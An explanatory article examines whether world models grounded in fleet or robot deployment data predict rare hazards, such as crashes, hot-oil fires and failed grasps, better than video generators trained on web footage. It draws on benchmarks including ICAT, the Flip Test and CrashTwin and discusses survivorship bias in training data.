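# Do world models grounded in real deployment data handle rare hazards better than simulators trained on internet video?

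## What is a data-grounded world model, and what is a tail event?

A world model is a neural network that predicts what a camera or other sensor will pick up next, given the current scene and, usually, an action that a vehicle or robot might take. For example, it can take the view through a windscreen and a planned path for the car, and produce the next few seconds of video. Companies that build self-driving cars and robots use these models as simulators, especially for dangerous situations that they cannot stage on a public road. How well the simulators handle those situations depends a good deal on the footage they were trained on. Most of that footage comes from the web. A smaller and costlier part comes from deployed vehicles and robots, and many developers hope it will correct the faults of the web data.

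*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University, traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in which they try out actions before taking them. The term is still used loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) applies it to any learned representation of an environment that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. For driving simulators, a narrower sense matters, in which a world model is a probability distribution, p(o′ | h, a). It gives the chance of each possible next observation o′, given the history h of the machine's observations and actions and its current action a. Without a, this is ordinary video prediction, which, as Zhu points out, averages over whatever the people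 in the training footage did. It predicts what usually follows a given view of a street, which is of limited help to an engineer who wants to know what happens if this car does not brake.

### How a video generator becomes a world model

Many current world models are built from diffusion video generators. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes how one such generator, Google DeepMind's Veo, works. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and restores it, first shrinks each video to a much smaller array of numbers. The developers add random noise to these arrays, and a second network learns to remove it. To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise and applies the second network repeatedly until a clean result remains.

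Pretraining is the first and largest round of this learning, on general footage. The chip maker NVIDIA pretrained the model family in *Cosmos 3* (2026) on 347.7 million clips cut from 3 billion source videos. Such footage is plentiful because it doesn't need a log of who did what. An internet-video simulator is a world model that learned mainly from such web footage. Post-training is any further training of the pretrained model, on narrower data or with a reward, which is a score that favours some outputs over others.

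Developers usually add action data after pretraining. *Most of the Way There* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) froze the original weights of a 33-billion-parameter generator and trained additional weights, equal to 0.34 per cent of the model, on about 65 hours of video from two kinds of robot. The video was paired with the commands each robot had received, such as where to move its arms and when to close its grippers. Training was concentrated on the noisiest stages of the denoising process, because layout and motion take shape there and the later stages mostly fill in appearance. This choice mattered more than how the commands entered the network. In one episode shown in the paper, the score for agreement with the real robot's run rose from 31.99 for the original generator to 76.74. The original generator's video also looked plausible but showed a different event, because an attempt to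 grasp an object can succeed, miss, or leave the object where it was, and the generator's input did not determine which would happen.

Adding an action input to a world model does not guarantee that the action affects the output. *Does the Action Matter?* (2026) describes a failure in which the model continues the observed motion and treats the action as optional. In a simulator with this fault, braking and not braking would produce much the same video.

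### Training, testing and the two kinds of loop

The shortage of safety-critical recordings (odd weather, unusual road layouts, near misses) is a main reason for building world models for driving, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). Developers use the models to generate such scenes as extra training material. The models can also let a car compare the predicted results of several manoeuvres before it commits to one. The case for simulated testing is, if anything, stronger in robotics, because testing on real hardware whether a robot will put plastic on a hot stove endangers the stove, the robot and the people nearby. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* reports a check of its simulator against more than 1,600 real trials. On ordinary tasks, the simulator ranked eight versions of a robot controller accurately but underestimated their success rates.

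In an open-loop test, the recording stays the same whatever the tested system does, and engineers compare the system's choices with the recorded driver's. If the system would have braked too late, it still receives footage from a car that braked in time.

In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it sees next. For example, if it brakes late, the obstacle appears closer. The simulator has to produce each new frame, and errors in those frames affect the system's later decisions.

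Zeng and Dong (2026) caution in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* that better open-loop accuracy does not necessarily mean safer behaviour in closed-loop use. When the same model is used for both closed-loop training and testing, its errors can also go undetected. Zhang and colleagues observe that if the model understates how easily cars skid in rain, a car trained in it may learn to drive too fast and then pass a test that contains the same mistake.

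### Tail events and the blind spot

A tail event is one so rare that ordinary data collection records few or no examples of it. The name refers to the long, thin end of a probability distribution. Coverage is the range of situations, actions and outcomes for which a dataset has enough examples to learn from, and even a very large dataset can have poor coverage. *Cosmos 3* filtered billions of videos, still had too few rare but important scenes from driving, robotics and warehouses, and added synthetic ones to compensate. A dataset can also cover a situation well but miss some of the actions and outcomes possible in it. For example, if a million clips show cars passing parked vans, and every driver who meets a pedestrian brakes in time, the clips don't cover what happens when a driver fails to brake.

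Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked delivery van into the path of a car. A simulator can get this wrong in three ways, each of which needs a different fix.

In the first case, nobody ever steps out from behind the van, even if engineers run the scene ten thousand times, so the driving system passes a test that contained no hazard. This is a missing event, a kind of hazard that the model cannot produce at all.

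A softened outcome is harder to spot. The pedestrian appears and the car holds its speed, but no collision follows because the pedestrian halts at the last moment or fades out of the picture, or because the car slows, contrary to its planned path. *ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from accident reports and safety guidance, divides an accident into an initial scene, a trigger and a hazardous outcome. A generator can render the scene and the trigger correctly and still get the outcome wrong. In the paper's example, a robot drops frozen food into hot oil, and several generators show calm cooking where a real pan could spit violently or catch fire.

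The third fault is wrong frequency, which can't be detected from any single video. The pedestrian steps out, the car hits her, and every frame is believable, but the event happens far more or far less often than on real streets. If, to use invented numbers, a pedestrian emerges once in 20,000 passes in the city and once in 200 in the simulator, an engineer who only counts simulated collisions will overstate the danger about a hundredfold. A car trained in that simulator might crawl past every parked van. If the simulator instead produced the event too rarely, a reckless driving system would look safe.

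A model that can generate a hazard on request may still be unable to predict one unprompted. An engineer can type "a pedestrian steps out and the car hits her", or mark the pedestrian's path frame by frame, and the model only has to render what the engineer specified. In prediction, the model is given only the street scene and the car's planned path, so it has to generate any hazard without being told to.

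Lai and colleagues tested six video generators on 200 cases. When the prompt stated the consequence, the generators depicted it in 84 to 94.5 per cent of cases. When the prompt gave only the actions, the best generator got from the initial scene to the documented outcome in 13.5 per cent of cases, and four of the six never did. The first test exaggerates the gap because it only required the consequence to appear, but this laxer criterion is unlikely to account for a fall from 84 per cent to zero.

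*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes a driving model that has both modes. In the first mode, the researchers draw boxes that fix where other road users will go, which tests how well the model follows instructions. Generated pedestrians followed their prescribed sideways movement closely, with a fitted slope of 0.84 where 1 would be exact. To test how well the model predicts movement on its own, the team withheld all information about future movement. In a field trial, they drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart, which in some runs emerged from behind a parked vehicle.

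The ability a developer needs depends on the job. Being able to draw a pedestrian is enough to test whether a car brakes for one that the test engineer has placed in the scene, but it doesn't help a car that uses its world model while driving to decide whether to slow down beside a van.

### What "grounded in deployment data" can mean

Deployment data are the sensor recordings, actions and outcomes that vehicles or robots log during real work. A data-grounded world model is one that developers have trained on, adapted to, reconstructed from or calibrated against such data. These methods differ in how they affect the model's handling of a rare hazard, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

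The most common way to ground a world model in deployment data is to train or fine-tune it on logs, much as Wang and colleagues did with their robot video. The model learns how the view from a particular machine's cameras changes when that machine steers or stops. It also learns about pedestrians who step out, but only as far as the logs contain them.

Another procedure rebuilds a recorded scene in three dimensions, often with Gaussian splats, which represent a street as a cloud of small translucent blobs. Engineers can then replay the drive with invented hazards added to the real street, such as a pedestrian behind a van that was in the recording. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, says such reconstructions break down visually when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one, because the cameras never captured what the new route would show.

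Developers can also add recorded failures to the training data, which is directly relevant to softened outcomes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, by a Wisconsin team, combined routine city driving with accident videos in nearly equal shares. The accident collection supplied 6,194 crash clips for training. These clips only partly count as deployment data. The collisions are real, but the team had to estimate each car's path from the video before using the clips to teach the model the effects of actions.

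In the last procedure, engineers count how often an event occurs in the logs, per mile or per pass, and adjust the simulator, or the weight they give its results, until the rates match. With the invented numbers above, each simulated step-out would count as one hundredth of an event. This can correct a wrong frequency, but it cannot restore an event that the simulator never produces, since any weight multiplied by zero is zero. The fleet must also have encountered the event often enough for engineers to measure its rate.

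Most systems combine web video with deployment data. The Wisconsin model builds on Stable Video Diffusion, a pretrained video generator, and Waymo's simulator adapts a general-purpose one. In an intermediate training stage of NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3*, 46 per cent of the video came from the general pretraining pool, 43.9 per cent was specialised clips of robots, driving and human activity, and the rest showed difficult motion and other hard cases. Comparing "internet" and "grounded" models therefore mostly means comparing how much deployment data, and what kind, developers have added to web video.

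The first argument for grounding is that deployment logs contain the signals the machine's own sensors produce. A web clip usually shows a street through one camera of unknown height and lens. A Waymo car also carries lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and the robot in Google DeepMind's tests has four cameras whose images must agree with one another. Logs also contain the commands that produced each change of view, which Zhang and colleagues regard as the scarcest input because nobody can scrape them from the web. The same first frame can lead to quite different futures under different steering, and video without commands shows only likely motion. Logs also record traffic events at their natural rates, such as how often people step out from behind vans in a particular city, and how far local drivers swing out to pass them. Uploaded footage probably gives a poor estimate of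 this behavior, since people tend to film and share what is unusual.

The argument against deployment data is that fleets record few disasters. Zeng and Dong describe rare events as sparse even in large driving logs, and the dangerous moments that logs do contain nearly all end safely because someone braked (survivorship bias). Waymo, whose cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, holds that a simulator trained only on a company's own road data learns from "limited experience", and it used general video for situations its fleet had never met. Wang and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning a whole generator on narrow data can erode what it learned in pretraining. A model fine-tuned on one company's driving data could therefore represent the road more accurately but lose some of the accidents it had learned from the web, and more miles without crashes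 would not restore them.

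## Do video generators trained on the internet leave out dangerous outcomes?

Narrow fine-tuning can erase a general video generator's knowledge of accidents only if it has some to lose. These generators can usually depict an accident that the prompt names, so they have learned what accidents look like, but they seldom predict one when the prompt doesn't mention it. The most direct evidence comes from ICAT, which Lai and colleagues released in April 2026 and later revised.

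### From a safety warning to a test case

The full benchmark has 909 cases, with 273 set in homes, 272 in laboratories and 364 in factories, and its robots range from a single arm to a humanoid. The cases derive from 350 short accident descriptions, which the team took from 88 documents. Only 42 of the descriptions come from reports of real incidents. The rest come from safety rules and guidance, which mostly list things not to do, so a language model turned the prohibitions into instructions to do what they forbid. For example, a rule to keep sodium away from water becomes an instruction to drop sodium into a beaker of water. The cases therefore cover many ways things can go wrong, but they don't show how often each one happens.

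The hot-oil case, for example, is based on an experiment by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission in which frozen, frost-covered battered shrimp went into an uncovered pot of oil at about 175 °C. Frost turns to steam almost instantly at that temperature and throws hot oil out of the pot, which can burn the cook or start a fire. For the test, an image generator drew the kitchen before anything had gone wrong. Human checkers rejected pictures that lacked a necessary detail, such as food that looked frozen. Across the benchmark, they rejected more than a third of the pictures. The video generator then received the picture and a description of the robot's movements. The description said that the food was frozen but did not mention splashing or fire. The generator therefore did not have to work out from the picture that the food was frozen.

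Each of the six systems generated eight videos per case, and three annotators scored every video without knowing which system had made it. They first judged whether the video kept the dangerous starting conditions and whether the robot carried out the risky action, then rated the outcome. Calm cooking scored 0, weak signs of the hazard 0.4, the right kind of accident at the wrong severity 0.7, and the right kind at the right severity 1. If the robot never dropped the shrimp, the outcome counted as 0 even if the pot caught fire. A full success required the right starting conditions, the right action and an average outcome rating of at least 0.8.

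Only the best of the eight videos counted, which favours the models. Even so, Google's Veo 3.1 produced the full chain in just 13.3 per cent of cases and OpenAI's Sora 2 in 7.37 per cent. The other four systems (Wan2.5, SkyReels-V2, HunyuanVideo and a robot-trained model called WoW) never did.

In some of these failures, the robot simply misses the pot, so Lai and colleagues also looked separately at cases in which the scene and the action were right. Veo 3.1 then produced the documented accident in 23.5 per cent of 515 cases, and Sora 2 in 17.3 per cent of 387. Counting all eight videos instead of only the best one lowers the rates to 14.7 and 9.8 per cent. Across a combined 754 such cases, SkyReels-V2, HunyuanVideo and WoW always scored zero for outcome.

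Veo's failures were often partial. In 238 of its 515 cases, nearly half, the selected video showed only some sign of the documented accident, or showed the right accident at the wrong severity. In another 156, it showed no sign of the accident. A developer who checked only whether something bad happened would pass many of these partial failures, even though a robot should respond very differently to a light spatter of oil than to a burning kitchen.

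A score of zero could also mean that the generator had shown a different but equally believable accident. Two new annotators rewatched 1,385 zero-scored videos and found such an accident in 117 of them, or about 8 per cent. The rest ended harmlessly. It also looks unlikely that Veo and Sora add accidents at random. For 72 cases, the team wrote a safe version that differed in one condition, such as thawing and drying the food before it went into the oil. Among the 68 pairs in which Veo got the scene and action right both times, it showed an accident in 16 of the risky versions and 2 of the safe ones. Sora showed an accident in 9 of the risky versions and 1 of the safe ones, out of 52 such pairs.

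These percentages are not accident probabilities. Frozen shrimp doesn't start a fire every time, so even a perfect simulator would score below 100 per cent, and nobody has measured how far below. Some of the cases are also debatable. Three safety professionals audited 300 of them and approved 251 on all counts, but dropping the other 49 changed the success rates given the right scene and action by at most 1.1 percentage points. Neither problem goes far towards explaining a score of zero in 754 cases.

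### Censorship, short clips and other explanations

Even the three systems that scored zero throughout could depict most of the accidents when the prompt named them, so these generators can usually produce an event such as a pot of oil burning. They lack, or fail to use, the connection between frost, hot oil and fire. If that is right, adding more web footage of fires may not help, because a clip that begins after a fire has started doesn't show what caused it.

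Another possible explanation is that companies' safety precautions block scenes, such as people getting burned, that their video generators could otherwise produce. Sora 2 refused 42 per cent of all requests. The researchers tried again, with more neutral wording for 214 of the cases, and left refusals out of the scores. When they counted only the first eight requests in their original wording and treated each refusal as a failure, Sora's score fell from 17.3 to 16 per cent. Refusals therefore had little effect on that result.

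Prompt rewriting is harder to assess. Veo 3.1 rewrites every prompt, and users can't switch this off. The rewriting might add or remove a hint of danger, so Veo's score reflects the whole service, not just the video model. Wan2.5 ran through a third party, and it is unknown whether its prompts were changed. But SkyReels-V2, HunyuanVideo and WoW did worst, and filters on a company's servers can't explain their scores of zero, because the team ran all three from downloaded weights with no filter and no rewriting.

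Safety training could make video generators leave out dangerous outcomes. A developer might remove violent clips before training, or reward pleasant videos afterwards, and the effect would remain in the downloaded weights. The models Lai and colleagues tested readily generated accidents on request, so any removal can't have been thorough. The models might still have learned to show harm only when a prompt asks for it, and Lai and colleagues accept that their experiment can't rule this out.

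Clip length confounds the comparison between systems. Veo 3.1 and Sora 2, the only systems with any successes, were also the only ones that made eight-second videos. The other four made clips of about five seconds. According to the source documents, the hazard begins within three seconds of the risky action in 94 per cent of cases, but in a five-second clip, a robot that takes four seconds to reach the pot leaves only one second for the oil to react. The team did not measure how much time remained after the action. The short-clip systems did fit the consequence into five seconds when the prompt named it, which suggests that time was not the main obstacle. However, a generator prompted to show a fire may also make the robot act sooner.

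A newer test, *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026), helps with the question of censorship because it involves nothing that anyone would want to censor. It gave 11 video models 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes, covering 25 everyday tasks. In one pair, for example, a box sits just far enough onto a desk to stay there in the first picture, and slightly further out in the second, so it must fall. A model passed a pair only if it got both endings right. Random guessing would pass 25 per cent of the pairs, and a model that always gave both pictures the same ending would pass none.

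The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, passed 18.3 per cent. Where the endings were clear enough to judge, the 11 models gave both pictures the same ending in 72 per cent of the pairs from real scenes and 89 per cent of the simulated pairs. Strict scoring accounts for some of the shortfall against chance, since two AI judges had to agree and an unclear video counted as wrong. But when the prompt stated what would happen, Gemini's pass rate rose to 73.7 per cent, which matches the ICAT pattern. Since no safety policy forbids showing a box falling off a desk, generators would probably miss many accidents even without safety training, though that training may well push them further towards harmless endings in kitchens and laboratories.

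The pictures did contain the necessary information. Gemini 4 Argon, a language model that looked at the same real scenes and answered in words, got 87.3 per cent of the pairs right, against 31.3 per cent for the best video model. It reached 93.3 per cent when it could also write small programs to measure distances in the image. Veo did well on the safe and risky twins, but those prompts specified in words whether the food was frozen. In the Flip Test only the position of the box changed, and no video model reacted to that reliably. Some of Veo's apparent grasp of hot oil may therefore be a response to the word "frozen".

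### A robot-trained model that also scored zero

WoW is the ICAT entrant closest to a data-grounded world model. In *WoW*, Chi, Jia and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that children learn physics by handling things rather than watching them, and argue that a video model needs the same kind of experience. They trained a 14-billion-parameter generator on 2 million recorded robot runs covering 5,275 tasks and 12 kinds of robot. The recordings came from three existing collections, Agibot, Droid and Robomind, and from the team's own machines. The model scored 80.16 per cent on the physical-law section of the team's own benchmark.

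In ICAT, the model with robot experience got the scene and the risky action right in 242 cases but never got the outcome right. HunyuanVideo got the scene and action right in 229 cases and SkyReels-V2 in 283, so robot experience gave no obvious advantage even in showing the action.

WoW's score of zero does not show that robot data are no help with hazards. WoW builds on an earlier version of Wan, a general video generator, and ICAT did not test that version without the robot training. The closest model it tested is Wan2.5, a later commercial system. The other downloadable models also scored zero, so the benchmark could not have shown WoW doing worse than them, or detected any improvement too small to produce a full accident.

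A simpler reason for the result may be that the training data contained few failures. Chi and colleagues removed clips that were static or shorter than 90 frames, kept only certain camera positions, and showed the model rare tasks more often. None of these steps selects for runs that went wrong, and showing rare tasks more often does not add failures if the robot completed those tasks successfully. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes existing robot datasets in general as heavily biased towards success, with few failures or missed targets. Laboratories are also unlikely to let a robot pour water on burning magnesium to get the footage.

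The bias shows up in much milder situations. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, a real attempt to lift a milk carton had failed. The model showed a successful lift with no visual flaws, even though its instructions said the attempt should fail.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, ran the controlled comparison that WoW's result lacks. They took successful robot runs, kept the opening movements, and altered the rest so that, for example, the gripper closed too weakly or let go too soon. They then carried out the altered movements to see which failed, because some still worked. Finally, they fine-tuned copies of the same model either on successful runs alone or on successful runs plus the new failures and the altered runs that still worked.

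They tested the models on 30 failed attempts by a real robot arm to pick up and place a cup. Before this fine-tuning, the model's prediction looked more like the recorded success than the recorded failure in 28 of the 30. Fine-tuning on successes alone left that number almost unchanged, at 27. Including failures in the training data reduced it to 10 in one training run and 12 in another.

The kind of failure used in training also mattered. In simulation, the team compared training on its altered runs with training on an equal number of ordinary failures by the robot's own controller. The model's predicted value for successful actions exceeded that for failing ones by an average of 0.124 after training on the altered runs, but by only 0.014 after training on the ordinary failures. An altered run begins the same way as a successful one, so the model has to link the different ending to the different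 action. An ordinary failure may start from a different position, which lets the model use features other than the action to predict the outcome.

After the repair, the share of successful runs that the model wrongly marked as failures rose from 31 to 38 per cent in the main simulated test. On one of the other three task sets, the new data made almost no difference. The method is also limited by the need to carry out the altered runs. Dropping a cup a few hundred times is easy, but runs involving a kitchen fire or a pedestrian in the road can only take place in a simulator or a carefully staged trial.

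### Car crashes, and what momentum can check

Car crashes are rare for any one driver, but thousands of dashcam owners have posted footage of theirs online. General video models still generated crashes poorly in 2025. In *Ctrl-Crash*, Gosselin, Luo and colleagues (2025) prompted an early version of NVIDIA's Cosmos for a head-on collision on a highway. In the video it generated, one car was lifted into the air by its rear end, and torn metal rose out of the road. Ctrl-V, a driving model given each car's path in advance, made one car disappear at the moment of impact.

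The team fine-tuned a general video generator on dashcam crash videos drawn from a filtered set of about 7,500. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real footage fell from 1,420 to 449.5, though the fine-tuned model was also given the cars' paths and the type of crash, which gave it an advantage. The researchers left out every scene with visible people to avoid generating violent content, so the fine-tuning gave the model no examples of a car hitting a pedestrian.

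Looking like real footage is a weak standard for a generated crash. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CrashTwin, a benchmark that checks the mechanics of the collision. It contains about 25,000 crashes from the driving simulator CARLA, covering seven common kinds of collision at junctions, and about 12,000 real crashes from online video. For each generated crash, software reconstructs the two vehicles' paths in three dimensions, estimates their speeds in the quarter-second before and after impact, and combines these speeds with known or typical vehicle masses.

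Momentum is mass times velocity, and in a brief collision the total should stay nearly the same, because the forces between the cars are much larger than those from the road. CrashTwin's momentum error is the size of the change in total momentum, divided by the sum of each car's mass times its speed before the crash:

J_p = |p_after − p_before| / Σ m·|v_before|

Kinetic energy, half the mass times the speed squared, may fall in a crash, since bending metal uses it up. It must not rise. The energy score therefore counts only gains:

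J_E = max(0, (E_after − E_before) / E_before)

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s runs into the back of an identical car at rest. Before the impact the total momentum is 15,000 kg·m/s and the total kinetic energy is 75,000 joules. A generator might continue the scene in any of these ways:

| After the impact | Total momentum (kg·m/s) | J_p | Kinetic energy (J) | J_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
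| Both cars move off at 5 m/s | 15,000 | 0 | 37,500 | 0 |
| Both cars move off at 10 m/s | 30,000 | 1 | 150,000 | 1 |
| The moving car passes through the other and continues at 10 m/s | 15,000 | 0 | 75,000 | 0 |

The first ending is an ordinary crash in which the cars stick together and half the energy goes into damage and heat. The second fails both checks because momentum and energy have doubled without a cause. The last ending is impossible, but it gets a perfect score because the cars never push on each other, so momentum and energy stay the same. The totals would also be correct if the stationary car vanished, because it had no momentum or energy.

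The benchmark therefore needs a separate check on the objects themselves. Chen and colleagues measure whether tracking software can follow each vehicle as one object throughout, and whether its appearance drifts from frame to frame. These measures catch a car that vanishes or turns into a different model, but may miss one that passes through another car without changing shape or color.

None of the eight generators produced crashes that were close to real ones. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2-14B had the lowest momentum error, 0.68, and the small SkyReel-1.3B had the highest, 0.96. Veo 3.1 scored 0.77 on a shorter version of the test. In one of its videos, two vehicles almost stopped on impact and then sped up again.

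The recorded crashes themselves had an error of 0.31, mainly because the reconstruction is imperfect. For a set of simulated crashes, the average error was 0.08 using the simulator's exact records and 0.27 using the reconstructed paths. Tyre friction also breaks the assumption that outside forces don't matter. When the team subtracted the most that friction could plausibly contribute, Cosmos-Predict2-14B still had an error of 0.57, and the ranking of the five models in that comparison barely changed.

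However, the scores mix two faults. CrashTwin assigns a fixed score of 1 when the vehicles never touch, because there is no collision to measure. A high average can therefore come from impossible crashes or from crashes that never happened. The energy scores do set an upper limit on how many videos lacked a collision. No video can score below 0, so an average of 0.60 for Cosmos-Predict2-14B means that at most 60 per cent of its videos lacked one. For SkyReel-1.3B the limit is 95 per cent, so nearly all of its videos could have lacked a collision.

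Each CrashTwin test scene also comes with a written description of the impact, so it resembles the ICAT prompts that name the outcome more than those that give only the actions. CrashTwin's results suggest that a video generator told to show a crash can still get wrong what a safety engineer would want to measure, such as how hard the cars hit and where they end up.

### What training on crashes changed

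Chen and colleagues then post-trained the smaller Cosmos-Predict2-2B on the benchmark's training crashes. Before post-training, the model's video showed a van passing through another vehicle without pushing it sideways. Afterwards, the van correctly pushed the other vehicle to the right.

Post-training on thousands of crashes also improved the average scores, but it improved the look of the generated crashes more than their physics. The momentum error fell from 0.89 to 0.65 and the energy score from 0.86 to 0.55, closing about 42 per cent of the gap to recorded crashes in momentum and half of the gap in energy. Post-training closed 94 per cent of the gap in frame-to-frame smoothness and 86 per cent of the gap in keeping each vehicle recognisable as the same object.

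Even the gain in momentum may come partly from vehicles that now touch where they used to miss, which removes the fixed score of 1 without making any collision more accurate. The team also says its training objectives penalise momentum and energy errors, so the model was trained on quantities close to those in the test. Every test scene was a crash, so a model that put a collision into every junction would do well here but be useless for ordinary traffic. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* addresses this risk with a model meant to favour neither crashes nor safe outcomes. The simulated cars approached at 25 to 50 km/h, so good results may not carry over to motorway speeds.

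The training crashes came partly from a simulator and partly from public video sites, and none came from the logs of a working fleet. The internet already had 12,000 usable crashes, but they had to be found, cut out of compilation videos and described. The model then had to train on them in quantity, because uneventful footage would have far outnumbered them in an ordinary pretraining mix. This approach doesn't require deployment logs, which may be a poorer source of severe crashes than web video.

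### Walls that do not stop anything

Interactive video models often let the camera pass through solid objects. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Non-penetrating World Models*, benchmarked six recent models that let a user steer the camera through a generated scene. They sent the camera straight at an obstacle on 100 routes and compared its path with the true layout. A video failed if the camera entered the obstacle or jumped across it between frames, or if the obstacle disappeared. On average, the models failed on 74 per cent of the routes.

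The researchers suspect that training videos rarely, if ever, pair a command to walk forward with a wall that blocks the way, because people who film themselves walking go around walls. Existing tests did little to reveal the fault because they mostly used clear paths, and one had removed blocked routes altogether.

Dai and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity contained the missing information. They left each generator unchanged and trained a small extra network to read that activity. This network could usually detect that a movement would hit something before the generator had produced the next stretch of video. When it replaced such movements with safe ones, the failure rate dropped from 74 to 16 per cent. As with the box on the desk, the generator had sufficient input but used it badly.

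The repair changes the command so that the camera stops at the wall or slides along it. This suits a virtual walk better than a crash test. In a driving simulator, a car that should hit the van would stop gently beside it, and the engineer would again see a softened outcome instead of a collision.

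## Do models trained on real driving logs foresee crashes?

Simulated cars often make that gentle stop even when nobody has altered the command, because nearly all the driving the models learned from ended safely. Crashes are rare, and when danger arises somebody usually brakes or swerves in time, especially if the driver is collecting data for research or industry. This survivorship bias gives *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* its title.

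Suppose, with invented numbers, that a log contains 10,000 moments at which a pedestrian steps out in front of a car. In 9,990 of them the driver brakes and nobody gets hurt. In the other 10 the driver doesn't brake, and 8 of those end in a crash. The log then puts the chance of a crash after a step-out at 8 in 10,000, which is a correct description of human drivers. An engineer who wants to know what happens if a car fails to brake needs a different number, 8 in 10. This equation connects the two:

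P(crash | scene) = Σ P(action | scene) × P(crash | scene, action)

The sum covers every action the driver might take. The engineer's number is one of the terms on the right, and its weight in the log is only 0.001. A model that ignored the car's action and always showed a safe ending would be right 9,992 times out of 10,000. Ten times as much driving would supply more examples of the failure to brake but leave that proportion unchanged. A real log may well contain no such examples.

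### A hundred crashes, half a second before impact

The Wisconsin team measured the effect on 100 dashcam clips in which the car carrying the camera crashed. They started predictions about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before the impact. Each model received one image and the car's actual path, but nothing about how anyone else would move. It then generated 25 frames of video. Reviewers marked whether each video showed a collision, without knowing which model had made it.

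The three models were Vista (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024), GEM (Hassan, Stapf and colleagues, 2024) and the team's own "neutral world model". A car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in half a second, so the crash is almost unavoidable by the latest starting point. From there, Vista generated the crash in only 9 of the 100 scenes, GEM in 12 and the neutral model in 86. Vista and GEM did worse from the earlier starting points. With 100 scenes, chance could move the neutral model's figure by about 7 points either way, far too little to explain the gap.

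The team also sorted the crash-free videos from the half-second start by what happened instead of the crash. Most often, the camera car left its assigned path, for example by slowing down or stopping. In another common group, the two vehicles moved at the same speed so the gap never closed, or the picture froze or fell apart. These two groups covered nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both Vista and GEM. In the rest, the other road user changed course or faded away. In one clip, a van crosses in front of the camera car and the two collide. In Vista's version the van vanishes, and in GEM's the camera car stops. For a rear-end crash, Vista's video shows the car in front keeping pace with the camera car, while GEM's shows it accelerating away.

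All of these outcomes are softened, but not all of them result from the model learning something false about traffic. When a car stops even though its input path continues, the model has failed to follow the action input, which could happen even if it had been trained on many crashes. When the video degrades, the cause may just be poor video generation.

The test probably favoured the neutral model in two ways. First, it started from a single image, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Gao and colleagues designed Vista to take up to three consecutive frames for this reason, whereas the neutral model had trained with one. On ordinary driving, with the path supplied, the error in the car's generated motion fell from 1.559 with one frame to 0.835 with three. Still, it's hard to believe that two more frames would raise Vista from 9 per cent to 86.

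The path worries me more, one might say, if one were the engineer relying on the 86 per cent.

 

The models received the path as four positions spread over the clip. When the clip starts half a second before impact, most of those positions come after the impact, when a real car may have stopped abruptly or slid sideways. The neutral model had trained on thousands of crash clips with paths of this kind, so it could have learned that an abrupt path means a collision. Vista and GEM received the same paths but had little or no training that linked them to collisions. The team smoothed the paths, which weakens the clue but doesn't remove it. An engineer testing a planned manoeuvre has no such information, because the plan doesn't include the crash.

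### Crash clips, weighted boxes and the missing control

The neutral model's routine driving came from 7,700 clips in nuScenes, a public dataset recorded with calibrated cameras. Another 7,939 clips came from the accident collection MM-AU, and 1,745 of those were calm stretches from early in the accident videos. Turns were scarce, so the team repeated every turning clip five times. Of the resulting 23,511 samples, 41 per cent showed a crash.

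The team also changed what the model had to get right. Ordinary diffusion training adds up the squared errors over the whole compressed picture, so a pedestrian who fills 1 per cent of it contributes little, and the model can blur her at almost no cost. The new loss multiplies each squared error by a weight:

W = 1 + q·A

Here A is large inside the boxes that mark road users and close to zero elsewhere, and q is 1 for frames where the model receives those boxes and 0 otherwise. The weight never falls below 1, so the model still has to learn the road and the buildings.

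A version trained without this weighting followed prescribed movements less closely, especially those of pedestrians, but that comparison concerns drawing a hazard on request. The team didn't report how often the unweighted version predicted crashes unprompted, and they didn't train a version without the accident clips. The 86 per cent could therefore be partly due to the weighted loss or the generation settings. For the neutral model, the team exaggerated the difference between its output and the original video generator's by a factor that rose from 1 in the first frame to 9 in the last, which may amplify whatever it learned from the accident clips. Vista and GEM ran at their own standard settings.

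Xu and colleagues ran the missing control in their robot cup experiment. Further training on successful runs alone, the nearest equivalent to an ordinary fleet log, barely reduced the number of false successes, while adding failed runs removed more than half of them. If driving works the same way, fine-tuning on a company's uneventful miles would adapt a model to the company's cameras and streets, but the model would still predict too few crashes.

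Their result also suggests a weakness in accident video, which lacks the matching successes that made the robot failures informative. A dashcam clip of a crash shows the outcome of only one action, and nobody can film the same approach again with the driver braking. Calm clips from earlier in the same videos help somewhat, since they share the camera and often the street. But a model can tell them from the crashes by the distance to the next car, without learning what braking would have changed.

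### Web video on both sides of the comparison

Vista and GEM learned to drive mostly from YouTube videos, so they are not really models of fleet data. Vista starts from a general video generator and was trained on about 1,740 hours of YouTube driving footage, with nuScenes added to teach it the effects of steering and speed. In *Generalized Predictive Model for Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe collecting that footage from 43 YouTube uploaders, chosen for the length and quality of their videos. They took 2,139 videos and cut out introductions and damaged frames. The same collection makes up 1,747 of GEM's 3,211 hours of driving footage.

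People who post long, high-quality recordings of their drives are unlikely to crash in many of them, so the experiment shows what a model learns from footage of calm driving, most of it from the web. Fleet logs also contain few crashes, because fleet drivers usually brake in time. A model trained on those logs would probably have the same fault, but the comparison doesn't include such a model.

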